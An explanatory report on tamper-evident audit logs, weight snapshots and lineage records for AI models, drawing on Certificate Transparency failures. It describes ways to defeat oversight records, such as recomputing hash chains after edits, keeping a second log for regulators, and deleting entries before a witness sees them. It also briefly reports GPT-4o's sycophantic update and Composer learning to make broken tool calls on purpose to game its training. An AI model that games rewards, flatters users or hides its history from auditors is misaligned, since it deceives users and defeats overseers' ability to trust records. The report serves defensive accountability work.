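# Audit logs, weight snapshots and lineage records for AI models that keep changing, and what a corrupted earlier record does to later updates

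## What gets recorded when a model changes, and how a record can be wrong

An AI model such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model responds to any input. Developers keep changing them after a model enters service, and this changes the model's behaviour, often in ways nobody could tell from the numbers. So a regulator, a customer or a court that wants to know why a model gave bad advice last March must first establish which weights were in use then, what the developer made them from, and who approved them for use. Developers can keep three kinds of record for this purpose: audit logs, weight snapshots and lineage records.

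### Weights, updates, snapshots and adapters

An update is any recorded change that turns one version of the weights into the next. It can be as small as a single training step, which Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, writes in essence as

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta_t \, g_t + \xi_t$$

Here $W_t$ stands for the weights at step $t$ and $\mathcal{B}_t$ for the batch of data used in that step. The loss measures how badly the model did on the batch. Its gradient $g_t$ gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it makes the loss smaller. The size of the correction is set by $\eta_t$, and $\xi_t$ is a random disturbance. The new weights are the old weights plus a small correction, so any mistake already in $W_t$ enters the calculation of $W_{t+1}$.

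Most updates large enough to be named consist of many such steps. Fine-tuning, for instance, means training an existing model further on new data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. Staff first train a base model on examples of good answers. They then score responses the model writes and adjust the weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. They often test many minor adjustments separately and combine them into one updated model, so a single update in the company's history can include many separate decisions.

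A snapshot, or checkpoint, is a stored copy of a model's weights at one moment. According to Nagaraj, current language models have somewhere between a billion and a trillion weights. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes. Storing a copy after every training step is impractical, so developers store one occasionally and need other records of what happened in between.

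Adapters take up far less room because the engineer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small additional set that works on top of them. The best-known method is LoRA. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) treats a model with an adapter as a child of its base model, just like a fully fine-tuned one, since each comes from exactly one earlier set of weights. An adapter file is useless by itself, so anyone who finds one has to learn which base model it belongs to.

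### One name, many versions

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and had released five major updates to it under the same name by May 2025. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, retrains its Composer model on users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company can ship a new checkpoint "as often as every five hours". If it kept up that pace all year, it would release about 1,750 versions.

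AI systems also do a growing share of the work of building their successors. In September 2026, Anthropic said that, by its own measure, its Claude models "lead" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, published an outside estimate in November, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The finding may hold only for well-specified tasks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.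 Human researchers remain in control of the work, but if AI systems write more of the training code and pick more of the data, fewer people will know a model's history from memory, and developers will depend more on written records.

A name is a poor way to identify a version, because one model can have several names. METR's report calls three unreleased models Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, but METR understood that they have other codenames inside Anthropic. A more reliable identifier is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash.

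Even the exact weights don't fully determine how a product behaved. When OpenAI found in April 2025 that an update had gone wrong, it first edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This changed the model's behaviour that night without changing the weights. For agents that keep memories and permissions between sessions, *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) finds that research has dealt more with accumulating this stored state than with recovering it when something goes wrong.

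### Three records for three questions

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes an imagined bank that fine-tunes an outside provider's model on old customer-service transcripts and puts it online to answer questions about mortgages. Months later, a customer complains that the assistant steered them to a product that the bank's own underwriters then called unsuitable, and the bank opens an inquiry.

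To find out what happened and when, the investigators need an audit log, a time-ordered record of events such as a version going live in a channel on a given day, a committee approving it, or an engineer applying an emergency fix. The Alan Turing Institute's *Model Development Audit Trails* also lists data versions, training settings and test results as things to log, and warns that a large project's logs, stored files and dataset versions can run to terabytes.

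A log entry can name the version of the model that answered the customer, but the bank needs the snapshot to load the same weights and try the question again. If it also kept the prompt and settings, it can reuse those too.

The lineage record links the snapshot to its parent model, training data, code and approvals. If the provider announces a defect in the base model, or the transcripts turn out to contain advice about a withdrawn mortgage product, the bank can learn from the lineage record that its assistant is affected. The log entry and the lineage record each include the hash of the snapshot file, so an investigator can check that all three records concern the same weights.

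Ojewale and colleagues write that this information is often scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, and that after a harm occurs, organisations frequently can't reconstruct which version was live or who approved it.

### A line of nine snapshots

The following example illustrates everything that can go wrong. A developer starts from snapshot S0 and applies eight updates, U1 to U8, storing a snapshot after each (S1 to S8). The problem occurs at U3. Engineers also fine-tune model B1 from S2 and model B2 from S5, and they train a student model, D, on text that S6 produces.

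```
S0 -U1→ S1 -U2→ S2 -U3→ S3 -U4→ S4 -U5→ S5 -U6→ S6 -U7→ S7 -U8→ S8
                |                       |       :
                B1                      B2      D (learns from outputs)
```

*Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) lists 143 models descended from the openly available model Qwen 2.5-7B. Some have a single parent, while others are merges that average the weights of several parents. The category "Other" includes models whose lineage is incomplete or unavailable.

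A broad definition of "descendant" is more useful for tracing faults: any later model made from a given one, directly or through others. D is a descendant of S6 in this sense because it learned its behaviour from S6's answers, and a fault in those answers can end up in D's. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on the sharing site Hugging Face, uses a narrower definition. It counts a model as derived only if it takes over another model's weights before further training, merging or quantization (storing each weight with fewer bits), which excludes D because it took over only what S6 wrote.

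### Four troubles at U3

Suppose an engineer correctly records a safety-test score of 71 percent in the developer's log entry for U3, and a month later someone who wants a better number overwrites it with 91. The entry is now damaged, meaning that its bytes changed after it was written. Nagaraj worries about this kind of editing, in which a firm removes the signs of a model's drift once they become inconvenient. A failing disk can also change the bytes, in a stored snapshot as easily as in a log entry. The damage doesn't affect the weights in service unless someone reloads S3 from a damaged file and continues training.

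A false record is wrong from the start. For example, the engineer might note that U3 used version 2 of a dataset when the run actually read version 3. The entry would be false even if S3 were an excellent model, and every later check of the entry's hash would pass because nobody had altered it since. Ogawa and colleagues point out that such errors arise easily on model-sharing sites, where naming a model's parent is optional, publishers report it themselves, and no mechanism exists to verify it. An honest mistake or a third party uploading the model again can be enough to cause one. Records that cover more than a single version can also mislead, regardless of how good the models are. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR compared Anthropic's public risk report from August 2026 with a private version and other internal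 data, and judged that the public one "overall understates" how fast development was accelerating.

In March 2026, Cursor left a gap in the public lineage of Composer 2 by announcing it without naming its parent, Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. VentureBeat reported that a developer routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy on his own machine and found the model's identifier there within hours. Cursor then confirmed the base model. One of its vice-presidents said the base accounted for about a quarter of the total computing effort, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Moonshot had permitted the use, which it called part of "an authorized commercial partnership" in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. Cursor's internal records may have been complete, but until the parent was made public,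 a customer who heard of a weakness in Kimi K2.5 could not have known that it might also affect Composer. Cursor has since named the same Kimi checkpoint as the parent of Composer 2.5.

With a faulty update the weights themselves are wrong, and the paperwork can be immaculate. OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Most of the tests looked good. So did the trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, and the company launched anyway, then began restoring the previous version on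 28 April. A truthful log of that week would have contained the new signal, the good scores, the testers' unease and the approval, and the update would have been just as bad. (OpenAI conceded that its public release notes had too little information about the changes, which is a separate failing.)

In a smaller case, Cursor's training pipeline for Composer used to discard examples in which the model had called a tool incorrectly. As a result, the model was never penalized for a broken call on a task it was likely to fail, and it learned to make broken calls on purpose. This could have happened even if the filtering rule had been logged accurately. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls as negative examples.

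In their pure forms, the four look like this at U3:

| Trouble | Log entry for U3 | Weights in S3 |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged entry | right when written, changed since | sound |
| False record | wrong when written | sound |
| Missing entry | absent | sound |
| Faulty update | right | wrong |

They can occur together, since someone who tampers with the weights has good reason to leave out the entry or write a false one.

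### How later versions depend on U3

How far any of this spreads depends on what ties the later versions to U3, and there are three separate ties.

One runs through the log. In a hash chain each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Nagaraj's version for model weights is

$$h_t = \mathrm{Hash}(W_t \,\|\, h_{t-1} \,\|\, \mathrm{Hash}(\mathcal{B}_t))$$

where $\|$ means joining the pieces end to end. Since $h_3$ goes into $h_4$, and $h_4$ into $h_5$, an alteration to what lies behind $h_3$ leaves every value from $h_3$ to $h_8$ out of step with the recomputed ones. The models themselves are no worse for it.

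Training also ties each snapshot to the one before it. Engineers computed S4 from the weights in S3, S5 from S4, and so on to S8, with B2 branching off along the way. A faulty U3 is therefore in the ancestry of all of them, but not of B1, which branched off at S2. Ogawa and colleagues point out that vulnerabilities pass from parent to child and never the other way, so a record that two models are "related" isn't enough to locate a risk unless it also shows which is the parent.

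One of these ties can exist without the other. Suppose the developer keeps one log for everything and fine-tunes B1 in the week after U5. B1's entry then comes after U3's in the same chain, so damage to the U3 entry disrupts the proof of B1's history even though nothing in B1 came from S3. D could be the reverse case. If another company trains D and logs it separately, no hash connects D to U3, but the fault may well have reached D through S6's answers.

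An earlier record can also affect later updates through people's decisions. Before Cursor deploys a checkpoint, it runs its test suites to make sure there are no significant regressions, which can only be judged against an earlier result. If the developer in the example works the same way and the log gives S3 a score that is too low, S4 can be worse than S3 and still pass, even if all the earlier weights were sound. Approvals can also become outdated as the model changes. Nagaraj uses the term "Continuous Validation Gap" for the stretch between a model's last formal validation and its current state. If a committee examined S2 thoroughly and later reviewers made only quick checks, S8 still relies on a judgement made six updates earlier. Ojewale and colleagues therefore want the log to record the scope of each test along with its result, including what the testers examined, which data they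 used, and which limitations they knew of when they signed off. A reviewer who finds only the words "passed safety testing" beside S8 can't tell whether anyone ran those tests on S8 or on S2.

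## How tamper-evident logs work and what they cannot show

A developer can record exactly what its testers examined, then rewrite the entry a year later. Tamper-evident logs make such a change detectable, usually with a hash chain, but they don't prevent it, because whoever controls a disk can change what's on it.

### Building a hash chain

Nagaraj's formula adds one value, $h_t$, to the chain at each step. On the line from S0 to S8, each step is a whole update, so the batch $\mathcal{B}_t$ stands for all the data used in update $t$. The logging software first hashes the weights in S0 to get $h_0$. After U1, it joins the weights in S1, the value $h_0$ and the hash of U1's training data end to end, and hashes the result to get $h_1$. It does the same after each later update, using the new snapshot, the previous value and the hash of the new data, so $h_8$ depends on all nine snapshots and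 the data behind all eight updates. With SHA3-256, the hash function Nagaraj picked, each value is 32 bytes long, however large the model is.

If someone alters the weights on file for S3, only $h_0$, $h_1$ and $h_2$ of the nine hashes still match when an auditor recomputes them. The tamperer could avoid this mismatch by finding a replacement for S3 that has the same hash as the original. Such files must exist, because there are far more possible files than possible hashes, but nobody knows a practical way to find one for a modern hash function.

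Nagaraj tested this on a chain of ten updates to a small classifier with 24 weights. He added 0.01 to the weights at step 3 and recomputed the chain from there. All eight hashes from step 3 to step 10 changed, and the old and new final hashes differed in about half their bits, as you'd expect if each bit were random. The count of eight follows from the formula and would be the same for a model with a trillion weights, but the test doesn't show how much compute hashing would take in a large training run.

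The formula also leaves out test scores, approvals and dates, which an investigator would want to protect. The person who changed U3's safety score from 71 to 91 would leave every value in this chain intact. In Nagaraj's design, the software sends a timestamp and several measures of the model's drift along with each hash, but the formula doesn't cover those either. A developer who wants the chain to protect any of this information has to include it in the hashed data.

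### Is the last hash enough?

Nagaraj concludes that a validator, an independent party who checks the model, "need only verify the chain tip" (the newest hash, or log head) to certify the whole history. This holds only if the validator already has the genuine head, which Nagaraj assumes in the last line of his proof, and if the logged data or their hashes still exist.

The check is easy to defeat without a genuine head to compare against. Suppose the developer replaces the weights on file for S3 and then recomputes $h_3$ to $h_8$. This takes six hash calculations and no secret knowledge. The new chain is consistent, so a regulator who sees it for the first time will find nothing wrong. A regulator who wrote down $h_8$ last year will notice that the log now ends in a different value. Someone who wrote down $h_5$ can also catch the change, because S3 comes before it, but $h_2$ wouldn't help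 because it's the same in both versions. A head therefore protects only the entries up to that point, and only against changes made after someone outside the developer has a copy of it. Nagaraj could compare the two final hashes in his ten-step demonstration because he had generated both chains himself.

A matching head doesn't prove that the files are intact, either. The developer could alter the S3 file, leave the log alone and go on publishing the old $h_8$. To catch this, the regulator has to recompute hashes from the files. Nagaraj's formula takes in the full weights each time, so tying S3 to $h_8$ requires the weights of all six snapshots from S3 to S8. For a trillion-weight model that's 12 terabytes, and if the developer has deleted S5 to save space, nobody can do the calculation at all. A small change to the formula fixes this:

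$$h_t = \mathrm{Hash}(\mathrm{Hash}(W_t) \,\|\, h_{t-1} \,\|\, \mathrm{Hash}(\mathcal{B}_t))$$

The log can then keep the 32-byte hash of each snapshot, and the regulator needs only the S3 file and a few hundred bytes of hashes. The check still works if S5 is lost, but nobody can rebuild S5 from its hash.

### Merkle trees

Even with short hashes, a long chain is slow to check. To show that entry 3 belongs to a log with a given head, the developer has to supply hashes for every entry after it. At two 32-byte hashes per version, that adds up to only about 112 kilobytes a year for a company that ships 1,750 versions, but it becomes a serious problem if the log has an entry for each training step or each action of a busy AI agent.

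Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, arranged the hashes in a tree instead. (Nagaraj calls his own design a "Merkle Weight Chain", but it's a plain chain.) For the eight updates in the example, the tree looks like this:

```
                    head
               /            \
          N1-4                N5-8
         /    \              /    \
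      N1-2    N3-4        N5-6    N7-8
      /  \    /  \        /  \    /  \
     U1  U2  U3  U4      U5  U6  U7  U8
```

The hashes of the individual log entries are at the bottom. The software joins them in pairs and hashes each pair, so N3-4 is the hash of U3's and U4's hashes together. It repeats this with the results until only one value, the head, is left.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. If an auditor who holds the head wants to check the entry for U3, the developer sends the entry and three hashes: those of U4, N1-2 and N5-8. The auditor hashes the entry, combines the result with U4's hash to get N3-4, combines that with N1-2 to get N1-4, and combines that with N5-8. If the final hash equals the head, the entry is third in the log, exactly as the auditor received it. The auditor doesn't need to see the other seven entries.

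A consistency proof shows that a newer log extends an older one without changing it. Say the auditor got a head after U6 and gets another after U8. The developer sends the hashes N1-4, N5-6 and N7-8. The auditor can rebuild the old head from N1-4 and N5-6, using a fixed placeholder for the part of the tree that was still empty. Replacing the placeholder with N7-8 gives the new head. If the developer had changed U3's entry between the two heads, N1-4 would have a different value, and no set of three hashes would produce both heads. Crosby and Wallach call a consistency proof an incremental proof and an inclusion proof a membership proof.

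The number of hashes in an inclusion proof is about the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries. A proof for a log of a million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. In a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype proved that a randomly chosen event was present with 3,100 bytes, while a hash chain would have needed 40 million hashes on average. The prototype added 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware handled the signatures. These rates are ample for recording versions of a model, and probably for recording most training steps too.

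They also found a way to prove that a list of search results is complete. Whoever submits an entry can flag it, for example as an emergency fix. Each node higher in the tree carries the flag if anything below it does, and the flags are included in the hashes. When an auditor asks for every emergency fix, the developer can leave out whole branches but must show that each one is unflagged. The auditor can then be sure of having received every flagged entry without reading the rest of the log. An emergency fix that nobody flagged at the time would be missing from the list.

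### Signatures, replaced keys and witnesses

The operator signs the head with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. This makes the head more useful as evidence, because the operator can't plausibly disown it later without claiming that someone stole the key. In Crosby and Wallach's design, the signed head also includes its position in the sequence, so the signature commits the operator to what the log contained after that many entries.

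A thief who steals the signing key could rewrite old entries and sign the result. Some logging systems limit the damage by replacing the key after every entry. For example, the software can use a secret key to compute a check value for entry 5, hash that key to get the key for entry 6, and erase the old key. A thief who breaks in at that point finds only the key for entry 6. Hashes can't be reversed, so the thief can't recover the earlier keys or alter entries 1 to 5 without leaving a trace. The thief can still forge entry 6 and everything after it, and may be able to delete the most recent entries unless someone else knows how long the log was.

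Crosby and Wallach call this kind of protection forward integrity and point out that it assumes the operator is honest until the break-in. An operator who secretly kept the first key can compute all the later ones and rewrite any entry. They prefer to assume that the operator may be dishonest from the start. That seems the better assumption for AI developers to design for, since the company that writes the log could also be harmed by what it records.

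A witness can detect when a dishonest operator rewrites the log. Each time the witness receives a new head, it asks for a consistency proof from the previous one. If the proof checks out, it can discard the old head, so it only has to keep one short signed value. If the developer rolls the log back to U2 and writes a new history from there, it won't be able to produce a consistency proof from the witness's head to the new log. The proofs consist of hashes, so the witness doesn't need access to the weights, the training data or even the text of the entries, and a developer that refuses to let outsiders see its models could still have a witness. However, the witness cannot tell whether the log's entries are true.

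Auditors also have to check the log's heads. Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one auditor is incorruptible, and they stress that an operator who knows nobody will ever check a particular head is free to tamper with the entries it covers. Auditors don't have to check every head, as long as each one has some chance of being checked. An operator who tampers regularly will then almost certainly be caught eventually.

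### AuditableLLM, a hash chain in a training pipeline

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AuditableLLM*, built a hash chain into the fine-tuning of a language model. The software logs each change to a LoRA adapter. The chain value is

$$h_t = H\big(h_{t-1} \,\|\, H(\mu_t \,\|\, h_{\Delta\theta_t} \,\|\, t)\big)$$

where $H$ is the hash function SHA-256, $h_{\Delta\theta_t}$ is the hash of the change in the adapter's weights, and the $t$ inside the brackets is a timestamp. The metadata, $\mu_t$, include the type of update, a label for the data and the reason for the change. This covers more than Nagaraj's formula does. If the developer put U3's safety score into the metadata, changing it later would break the chain. The log is also small, because it holds hashes in place of weights and data.

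The team tested it on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with about a billion weights, which they trained on a single workstation to predict people's film ratings. Logging increased the time for a thousand training steps from 59.6 to 63.0 seconds, or 5.7 percent, and produced a 0.61-megabyte log. Accuracy barely changed, at 55.24 percent with logging and 55.39 percent without. The differences were similarly small when the team used the system to record the removal of training examples from the model.

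In one security test, researchers tampered with a 1,000-entry log by deleting an entry, changing the order of entries or corrupting a hash. In 20 trials of each kind of tampering, the checking program found the first bad entry every time, in about 0.04 seconds.

These tests show that the software works and adds little time for a small adapter, but they provide little evidence about the overhead for large models. Li and colleagues argue that the overhead depends mainly on the number of updates. However, hashing made up 97.1 percent of the added time, and it takes longer when more weights change. An adapter typically has less than 1 percent as many weights as the model. If a developer fine-tuned all the weights of a trillion-weight model, each entry would require hashing two terabytes, which would take around 17 minutes at two gigabytes per second. Logging could still be practical if the developer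 split the work between machines or logged whole updates instead of single steps, but the 5.7 percent figure won't apply to such a model.

None of the three kinds of attack in the tampering trials involved recomputing the later hashes. The checking procedure that Li and colleagues print goes through the log entry by entry, compares each stored link with the value it computes, and accepts the log if they all agree. It doesn't compare the final value with one that the auditor got earlier, so a fully recomputed chain would pass, and so would a log with its last 50 entries cut off. An auditor who also has the snapshots can check the logged changes against the actual weights, but this wouldn't reveal a rewritten date or reason.

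As a remedy, their wider design has the auditor issue a signed certificate containing the current chain value after each successful audit. An auditor who keeps these certificates can compare them with the log at the next audit. The guarantee thus comes from the auditor's copy, as it does in Nagaraj's proof. Li and colleagues also assume that the provider carries out the training as prescribed but may later try to hide something in the log. Their design is not meant to detect a provider that trains the model in private and then invents a complete, consistent history. Stopping that, they write, would take further safeguards such as trusted timestamps or secure hardware.

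### What an intact log can still hide

Even if the developer properly uses signed heads, a Merkle tree and an independent witness, a false record, such as the entry that names version 2 of the dataset when U3 used version 3, would still pass every check. If the training software itself hashes the data while reading it, the hash will match version 3, and anyone with a list of dataset hashes can see that the label is wrong. This works well against honest mistakes but does little against a developer who controls the training software and can make it log any hash. The hashes also don't show that training on this data turned the weights in S2 into those in S3.

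Missing entries are even harder to detect. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a small open-source package by Brian Kuan that runs inside an AI agent and records its calls to tools and models, the data it accesses, and the approvals it gets. Each action becomes one line in a file, along with the hash of the previous line. A customer can check the file without a key or the vendor's permission. But if the vendor removes an embarrassing day and recomputes the hashes, the file will still pass the check. The article treats a chain held by the vendor as proof that nobody altered or reordered the records. That claim is too strong, because recomputing the hashes hides edits as well as deletions.

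Kuan's answer is a witness that regularly stores the number of records and the latest hash. A vendor that acts as its own witness proves nothing to its customers, so he plans to fund the project by offering a hosted service. Once the witness has stored a count and hash that cover a record, the vendor can't remove that record unnoticed. The vendor can still remove a record before the witness stores the next count and hash, and an action that the software never recorded leaves no trace in either. The incentive to use such tools is currently commercial. Kuan says vendors adopt the log because it helps them close deals, though most of his users so far are engineers and security researchers trying it out.

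Some logs skip training steps on purpose. Nagaraj considers it impractical to log every step, so in his scheme the software writes an entry only when the accumulated change in the model's answers to a fixed set of inputs passes a threshold. In a simulation of 500 steps, a model that wasn't learning produced no entries, a slow learner produced 29 and a fast one 128. This keeps the log short and puts the entries where the model is changing most. But a month without entries could mean either that the model was stable or that someone switched off the logging. Nagaraj suggests treating unusually long gaps as a warning.

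The web has a better way of dealing with missing entries. Websites prove their identity with certificates from specialised issuers. In 2011, attackers broke into the Dutch issuer DigiNotar and obtained false certificates, including one for Google. Engineers at Google responded by designing public logs of certificates. *A hard look at Certificate Transparency, Part I*, from Educated Guesswork, explains that publishing certificates is enough to expose honest mistakes, but a dishonest issuer could leave a false one out of the log. To make unlogged certificates useless to attackers, the visitor's browser rejects any certificate that doesn't come with proof that it's in the log.

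The software that loads a model's weights could similarly refuse any snapshot without an inclusion proof, so that a developer who skipped the log entry for U3 couldn't put S3 into service. A company that downloads an open model could enforce this rule on its own machines. People who use ChatGPT never receive the weights, so they would have to rely on OpenAI, or on an outsider with access to its servers, to enforce it.

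Even a complete and truthful log may not be the only one. A developer could keep two logs that are identical except that S3 scores 71 percent on the safety test in one and 91 percent in the other. Its engineers use the first, and the regulator gets the second. Both logs have valid signatures, and every inclusion proof checks out against its log's head. Educated Guesswork describes the same attack on certificate lists, in which a website's owner sees a clean list while the victim sees one that contains the attacker's certificate.

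The two logs have different heads, so someone who obtains both can expose the trick. If the operator has signed two different heads for the same number of entries, the pair is proof of cheating that anyone can verify. If the heads cover different numbers of entries, the holder can ask for a consistency proof, which the operator won't be able to supply. Crosby and Wallach therefore want everyone who submits entries to forward the heads they receive to auditors, who compare them. Alternatively, the operator can publish each head somewhere that all readers will see the same thing, such as a newspaper. If a regulator is the only outsider who receives a developer's log heads, and the heads are never published, the regulator has nothing to compare them with.

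## What one damaged entry does to a log

Certificate Transparency, the system of public web certificate logs that grew out of the DigiNotar break-in, is the largest long-running test of Merkle-tree logging. Anyone can read the logs, so website owners can look for certificates that someone else obtained in their site's name. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed receipt that commits the operator to adding the certificate to the tree, and browsers check for these receipts. Independent monitors download the entries, rebuild the tree and compare the result with the head that the operator signed. Since 2016, hardware faults, overload and botched maintenance have put several of these logs out of use.

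### One wrong bit in Yeti 2022

On 30 June 2021, Andrew Ayer's monitoring program, Cert Spotter, raised an alert about Yeti 2022, a log belonging to the certificate company DigiCert. The program had downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries and computed a head that differed from the signed one. Ayer traced the mismatch to entry 65,562,066, whose hash wasn't in the tree. DigiCert then reported that the entry had "shifted one bit" before the company signed the head. Ayer's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021), on his site agwa.name, describes how he checked this by flipping each bit of the correct hash in turn until he found a value that was in the tree. The first byte of that value was 182 instead of 183. The cause was probably a hardware error or a cosmic ray.

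DigiCert still had the correct certificate but couldn't use it to repair the log. To keep the signed head, it would have had to find other data that produced the wrong hash, which would have meant breaking the hash function. To correct the hash, it would have had to sign a second, different head for 65,569,149 entries, which is what a cheating operator would do. So every head that covers more than 65,562,066 entries commits to data that nobody can supply. Heads for shorter versions of the log are unaffected.

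The other certificates were intact. In principle each still has a valid inclusion proof, because the log can supply the wrong hash as one of the values in the proof. A monitor could also have entered the wrong hash by hand and continued. That would have been safe here, since nobody could forge a certificate whose hash differs from another's by exactly one bit, but every monitor's software would have needed a permanent exception. O'Brien (2021) reports in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* that Chrome's team decided to retire the log because the error would disrupt monitoring for as long as the log stayed in use. O'Brien found no evidence that DigiCert was at fault. DigiCert stopped accepting entries, and Chrome stopped treating Yeti 2022 as a working log on 21 July.

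### When a good copy survives

A log has a much better chance of recovery if the hashes are right and only the data has changed. This happened with Cloudflare's Nimbus 2018 log, which returned entries that didn't match its signed head. According to Ayer, the operator was able to correct what the log returned.

Oak 2022, a log run by the certificate issuer Let's Encrypt, took more work. In December 2021 its engineers split up the database, and their copying tool missed some rows. Before they had filled the gaps, the log received certificates it already held. It normally recognises duplicates, but with the old rows gone it stored these certificates again under the new date. The old entries then pointed to the new rows, so an entry from 24 November, for example, now showed 9 December. Gable (2022), in *Oak 2022*, traced most, and perhaps all, of the resubmissions to Let's Encrypt's own monitoring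 program, which resubmits old certificates as a test but raised no alarm when the log accepted them as new.

Nobody reported the wrong dates until 22 March 2022. Let's Encrypt then scanned about 160 million entries in just under eight hours and found 3,483 whose dates were out of order. Comparing these with Google's mirror, a full copy of the log, showed that 370 were corrupt. Fetching the correct versions took 12 seconds, and the engineers had restored them by 28 March. They could check Google's copies against the tree's hashes, which were in a separate table that the accident hadn't altered.

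The errors lasted more than three months because most monitors read only new entries, and these entries had been correct when the monitors read them. Gable points out that a dishonest operator could exploit this by logging a certificate properly, waiting for the monitors to read it, and then showing everyone else something harmless in its place. Let's Encrypt therefore planned to reread its logs regularly from the beginning. A witness to a model developer's log would also miss an entry altered later if it only asks for consistency proofs.

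In Nessie 2024, another DigiCert log, a bit flipped earlier in the process, before the software hashed the entry. Ayer reported in May 2023 that the public key in entry 65,051,339 didn't match the one in the certificate data stored with it. Because the hash was computed from the wrong key, anyone who rebuilt the tree would have got the signed head, and only a comparison of the two keys exposed the error. A good copy of the certificate was again no use, because DigiCert couldn't correct the entry without contradicting heads it had already signed. Chrome retired the log on 30 May.

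### The same faults at U3

Any of these could happen to a model log. Suppose the developer uses the hash chain that stores a short hash of each snapshot, and a bit of $h_3$ flips before the software uses it to compute $h_4$. An auditor who recomputes the chain from the original files will get the logged values for $h_0$ to $h_2$ but different ones for $h_3$ to $h_8$. S4 to S8 now fail the ordinary check, though the models may be excellent and their entries accurate. The auditor can still recover the history by hand. The value computed from $h_2$, S3 and U3's data differs from the logged $h_3$ by a single bit, and as with Yeti 2022, nobody could forge files that gave so close a match. If the auditor then accepts the wrong $h_3$ as given, the links from there to $h_8$ check out, because the software computed $h_4$ from it.

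If the bit in U3's entry flips after hashing, as in a damaged database, all the logged hashes are still correct and the developer only needs a good copy of the entry. If it flips before hashing, every check passes even though the log contains an accidentally false record.

An auditor can use a hash to detect that an entry has changed and to test guesses about what it originally said, but can't read the original from the hash. If someone overwrote U3's score of 71 with 91 and no copy survives, an auditor who knows that the rest of the entry is intact can try every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which one reproduces the logged hash. Ayer found the flipped bit in Yeti 2022 in much the same way. A paragraph of testers' comments can't be recovered like this because there are too many possible texts to try. Even finding a single wrong bit in a two-terabyte snapshot is impractical, since there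 are 16 trillion bits to try.

### What usually kills a log

Flipped bits are rare. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counted 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, of which 16 were fatal to the log:

| What went wrong | Fatal | Not fatal |
|---|---|---|
| The log issued a receipt but never added the certificate | 6 | 0 |
| The operator signed an inconsistent head | 4 | 0 |
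| The log was down for several days | 3 | 2 |
| The log added certificates too late | 0 | 5 |
| The log lost data | 1 | 0 |
| An entry was inconsistent | 1 | 0 |
| The signing key was compromised | 1 | 0 |

Ayer blames six of the failures on software that issues receipts first and adds the certificates to the tree later, and he suspects the same cause in four more. He attributes another six to keeping the log in an ordinary database, which is hard to recover after a fault and slow under heavy use. Two came from configuration mistakes (such as reusing a real log's key for a test log), one from manual administration and one from a lack of resources. Cosmic rays caused two, presumably Yeti 2022 and Nessie 2024. None of the categories quite fits Oak's wrong dates, so the number of recoverable faults is probably higher.

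Only one of the 23 known failures came from an attack. In May 2020, attackers used flaws in a server-management program to break into DigiCert's Log Server 2 and may have obtained its signing key. DigiCert (2020) did not believe that anyone had misused the key, but shut the log down anyway. The low share of attacks among certificate log failures is a poor guide to AI developers' logs. Certificate logs mostly record what other companies did, but an AI developer's log records the developer's own conduct, so the developer has more reason to tamper with it. The tally also leaves out any tampering that nobody caught.

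Nessie 2025 shows how the most common fatal failure happens. Its database needed at least 20,000 disk operations a second but was limited to 10,000. Monitoring software sent alerts from 20 March 2025, but nobody acted on them until 31 March. By then, the log had issued receipts for certificates that never reached the tree. In the discussion that Blevins (2025) opened with *DigiCert working to address log issues*, DigiCert's staff blamed alert fatigue, gaps in training and unclear ownership.

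Blevins also warned that Yeti 2025, which used the same code, might fail in the same way. It had 1.25 billion entries, and DigiCert had tested the code only up to a billion. Blevins (2025) reported in *DigiCert Yeti2025 issues* that the log's database fell behind at the end of April. DigiCert paused submissions, added 12 database nodes and resumed on 2 May. In July Chrome's team retired the log. Ibarra Lopez (2025), in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*, attributed this to "unrecoverable errors" but gave no further detail. Overload seems a likely cause, but the announcement doesn't confirm it, and nothing points to a flipped bit.

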